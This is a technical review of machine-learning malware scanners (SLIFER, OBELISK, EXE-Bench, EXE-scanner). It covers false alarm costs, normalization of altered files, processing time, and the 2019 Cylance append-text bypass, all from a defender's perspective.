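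A program's score can vary even when the emulator is given the original program. Nebula sometimes scored a program differently after an attack that added only content the program never used. The emulator had apparently given the two versions different file names, and some system functions returned different values each time a program ran. Nebula already filters details such as memory addresses out of its records, and it could also replace file names and times with fixed values.

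### One million harmless files a day

Suppose a scanner checks one million harmless files a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 files. If a normalizer raises the rate to 0.2%, analysts would have another 1,000 false alarms to review each day. At five minutes per alarm, that would take 83 hours, or the working time of about ten people.

Each alarm also becomes less likely to be correct. If 1,000 malicious files arrive on the same day and the scanner catches 900, then 900 of 1,900 alarms are correct, or 47%. With the higher false positive rate, 900 of 2,900 are correct, or 31%. Even if the normalizer let the scanner catch all 1,000, only a third of the alarms would be correct.

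The vendor could raise the threshold to get back to 0.1% false positives, but this can make the scanner miss much more malware. In *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024), EMBER trees caught 90.88% of unaltered malware at 1% false positives, 52.44% at 0.1% and 37.46% at 0.01%. The 2023 study measured EMBER's 30-point loss from full cleaning at 1%, ten times the rate in this example.

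Signature rules have no threshold to adjust, because a rule either matches or doesn't. In their 2025 study, Ponte and colleagues tested 2,700 public rules on two collections of files. The rules caught 24% of malware in the main collection and 34% in a separate one from April 2022, and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless files in each. At that rate, a million harmless files would produce about 9,000 false alarms before the model scored anything. Some of the flagged files were borderline software that a few antivirus products also flagged, but others were legitimate Python installers. A list of 2,648 Windows system files prevented no false alarms in the April collection, because it matched none of the 10,000 harmless programs there.

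The study's main question was whether a model needs to train on files that the rules already recognize. The researchers trained decision trees and another type of classifier only on the remaining files. At a 1% false positive rate, the rules and trees together matched a model trained on all the files, and they did better on the April files. Like the case for training on normal forms, this result favours training each stage on the kind of file it will receive in use.

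### Files that a stage cannot process

A normalizer will sometimes fail on a malformed file, and the scanner must still return a verdict. When a stage of SLIFER fails, SLIFER passes the file to the next stage. If no stage raises an alarm, it labels the file harmless. The table compares this policy with labeling a file malicious when a stage fails on it.

| Collection | Failures count as harmless | Failures count as malicious |
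|---|---|---|
| Malware from before 2018 | 94% detected, 4.1% false positives | 97% detected, 38% false positives |
| Files from April 2022 | 89% detected, 6.4% false positives | 96% detected, 26% false positives |

Most failures came from emulation. Run alone, Nebula could not process 39% of the files in the older collection and 45% in the newer one. EMBER's feature extraction failed on 5.4% and 0.036%, respectively. A cleaner resembles feature extraction more than emulation, but even rare failures matter at low false positive rates. If a cleaner failed on 0.1% of harmless files and the scanner flagged them all, the false alarms in the example could double from 1,000 to 2,000.

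Ponte and colleagues recommend treating a program as harmless when its analysis fails, but acknowledge that this could let malware through. In their section-injection test, SLIFER caught 86% of 388 altered programs, and half of those it missed had caused an analysis failure. An attacker might cause such failures on purpose, as the malware with 97 sections seems to have done to ClamAV.

A safer policy is to treat a failed normalization as a reason for closer inspection and send the original file to the later stages. The SLIFER paper suggests falling back on models such as MalConv, which need no feature extraction. But MalConv would then read the uncleaned file, so an attacker who breaks the normalizer could use padding again. ByteShield also works without parsing the file and would be a better fallback, at least against padding no larger than its mask can cover.

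Other studies left such files out. The rule study excluded four files whose features it could not extract. Kozak and colleagues used only malware that a standard parsing library handled correctly. These exclusions make models easier to compare, but they remove the files on which a normalizer is most likely to fail.

### Processing time

SLIFER averaged 0.2 seconds per malicious file and 6.3 seconds per harmless one, because harmless files usually pass through every stage. At that speed, scanning a million harmless files a day would require 73 machines running continuously.

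OBELISK, the layered system that Ponte and colleagues presented in 2026, saves time by emulating only the files its static model is unsure about. The researchers kept only the 236 signature rules that had never flagged a harmless training file. These rules classified about 13% of the test files with very few false alarms.

OBELISK's evaluation trained the system on about 100,000 programs and compared 37 configurations on another 37,000. Extracting features took about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulation took about 8.1 seconds. A configuration that emulated every file the earlier stages hadn't flagged averaged at least 4 seconds per file. Most of the others were about ten times faster, and one of the fastest still caught about 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The evaluation excluded files that failed during processing, so these figures don't include the time spent handling them.

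In a system like this, a normalizer could add more time by lowering the model's confidence than by cleaning files. Suppose cleaning takes 0.01 seconds per file, or less than three hours for a million files. If the model also becomes less confident, so that 7% of harmless files go to the emulator instead of 5%, the extra 20,000 runs take 45 hours. In the older tests, unpackers that run the program and normalizers that rewrite code took ten seconds or more per file, so they suit the few files that would otherwise go to a sandbox.

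Cleaning can also save time. Attacks slowed OBELISK down, partly because added content made feature extraction take longer and partly because more files reached the emulator. When the attacker used padding, deleting the overlay before extracting features would avoid the extra extraction time.

EXE-Bench shows how a small delay can affect the choice of detector. Ponte and colleagues trained its 30 static detectors on about 600,000 programs and timed them without a graphics card, since many customers' computers lack a powerful one. Each detector's score is

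*S* = (*P* + *T* + *R* + e^(−*t*)) / 4,

where *P* is the F1 score on files from the training period, *T* the average F1 score on later files, *R* the robustness score and *t* the average time per file in seconds. The EMBER trees came first with 0.86, and BBDNN second with 0.85. The trees' time score of 0.87 corresponds to about 0.14 seconds per file. A normalizer that added 0.1 seconds would lower the trees' total to 0.84, putting them behind BBDNN unless it improved one of the other scores.

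Normalization could still be faster than some alternatives. BBDNN with random deletion took about 3 seconds per file (a time score of 0.05), even though the researchers used only 100 copies of each file instead of 1,000. They left out detectors that rely on a disassembler, partly because disassembly adds a delay. A code normalizer would add that delay too.

Changing a normalizer also means processing the training files again. Once the features are ready, the EMBER trees in EXE-Bench train in four minutes. But extracting features from 600,000 normalized programs would take about 43 hours on one machine at OBELISK's rate of 0.26 seconds per file.

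### How the stages share the work under attack

Signature rules contributed more to SLIFER's robustness than the emulator did. Its detection of malware with injected sections fell from 86% to 71% without the rules and to 76% without the emulator. Adding rules also made the detectors in the 2025 study harder to evade by section injection.

The OBELISK tests show that this protection depends on keeping its rules secret. The researchers altered 700 malicious programs by padding and section injection, and varied how much the attackers knew about the system. In the version that emulated every unflagged file, the rules stopped about 75% of attacks when the attackers didn't know the rules and about 25% when they did.

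That slow version was also the most robust overall. In the fastest version, the static model cleared so many files that an attacker could often succeed by fooling that model alone, and the emulator stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Normalization might help most in a system like this, at least against padding, because no later stage catches malware that the static model has cleared.

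In EXE-Bench, the EMBER trees scored 0.80 for robustness against attacks that modify headers, insert content or inject sections, while MalConv scored 0.18. The choice of detector can therefore greatly affect robustness even without a normalizer.

None of these four studies compared the same system with and without a normalizer, so they do not show how much normalization would help or hurt a complete scanner. OBELISK's code is public, so researchers could make this comparison by adding a normalizer before its static model, retraining that model, and measuring false alarms, emulator time and failed files along with detection.

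### EXE-scanner

Retraining can make a detector miss malware it used to catch. When Kozak and colleagues retrained EMBER trees from scratch with altered malware included, detection of altered malware rose from 91.18% to 98.24% at a 1% false positive rate. But the new model missed 169 malicious files that the old one had caught, and it flagged 154 harmless files that the old one had passed. Kozak and colleagues note that PEberus and Abusnaina and colleagues' cleaner also require retraining, and that neither evaluation measured this kind of loss.

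Their alternative, EXE-scanner, leaves the main model unchanged. It is a second set of decision trees that rechecks only the files the main model classifies as harmless, so it cannot undo a detection. The researchers trained it on 100,000 harmless programs and about 119,000 altered malicious files from seven attack tools. The table gives the percentage of altered malware detected, with thresholds set on the files from before 2022.

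| False positive setting | Main model, before 2022 | With EXE-scanner, before 2022 | Main model, 2022–2024 | With EXE-scanner, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.18 | 97.27 | 69.58 | 69.70 |
| 0.1% | 52.35 | 78.04 | 47.39 | 48.14 |
| 0.01% | 31.94 | 71.10 | 26.19 | 28.63 |

EXE-scanner helped most at strict settings, but hardly at all on newer files. On those files, the setting meant to give 1% false positives gave 3.51%, while the 0.1% setting gave 0.03%. A vendor therefore has to keep checking its thresholds, whether or not it uses a normalizer.

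EXE-scanner raised ten commercial products' detection rates for altered malware from 76–97% to 89–98%. At its strictest setting, it caused no new false alarms among about 24,000 harmless files. However, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% could easily go unnoticed in a test of that size, and would mean 100 extra alarms a day in the example.

When attackers searched against MalConv and EXE-scanner combined, detection of GAMMA's section injection was 99%, up from 59% with MalConv alone. Detection of files altered by MAB-Malware rose only from 10% to 18%.

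EXE-scanner relies on traces such as file size, the number of sections, header size and the amount of readable text. Removing the overlay shrinks the file and deletes any text the overlay contained, so EXE-scanner should receive the original file even if the main model receives the normalized one. The researchers warn that using file size could cause false alarms on large legitimate programs.

### What Cylance changed

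In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that adding text to malicious files could get them past an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance. According to the copy of its post in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all of the top ten malware of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and says Cylance's own tests found 50%.

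BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. By 21 July, three days after the disclosure, the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers. It said customers' computers would receive new software over the next few days. A vendor that updates a normalizer in stages would have a similar gap, during which the same file could have two normal forms and two verdicts.

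According to the company's explanation in SecurityWeek, a parser extracts features from a file before the model scores it. The company added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also trained or adjusted the model to notice when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The parser controls have the same aim as normalization, but the company did not say whether they delete the added text, ignore it or rely on recognizing an attack. If they have to recognize the attack, an attacker may find text they miss. Removing a feature is closer to normalization, since it prevents the attacker from using that feature to change the score and the model from learning from it.

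CERT/CC expected the patch to block the specific text Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough freedom to create such attacks, and it advised customers to add other protection, such as scanning on mail servers. Its note gives no detection or false positive rates for the patched product, so it does not show how much accuracy the company gave up.
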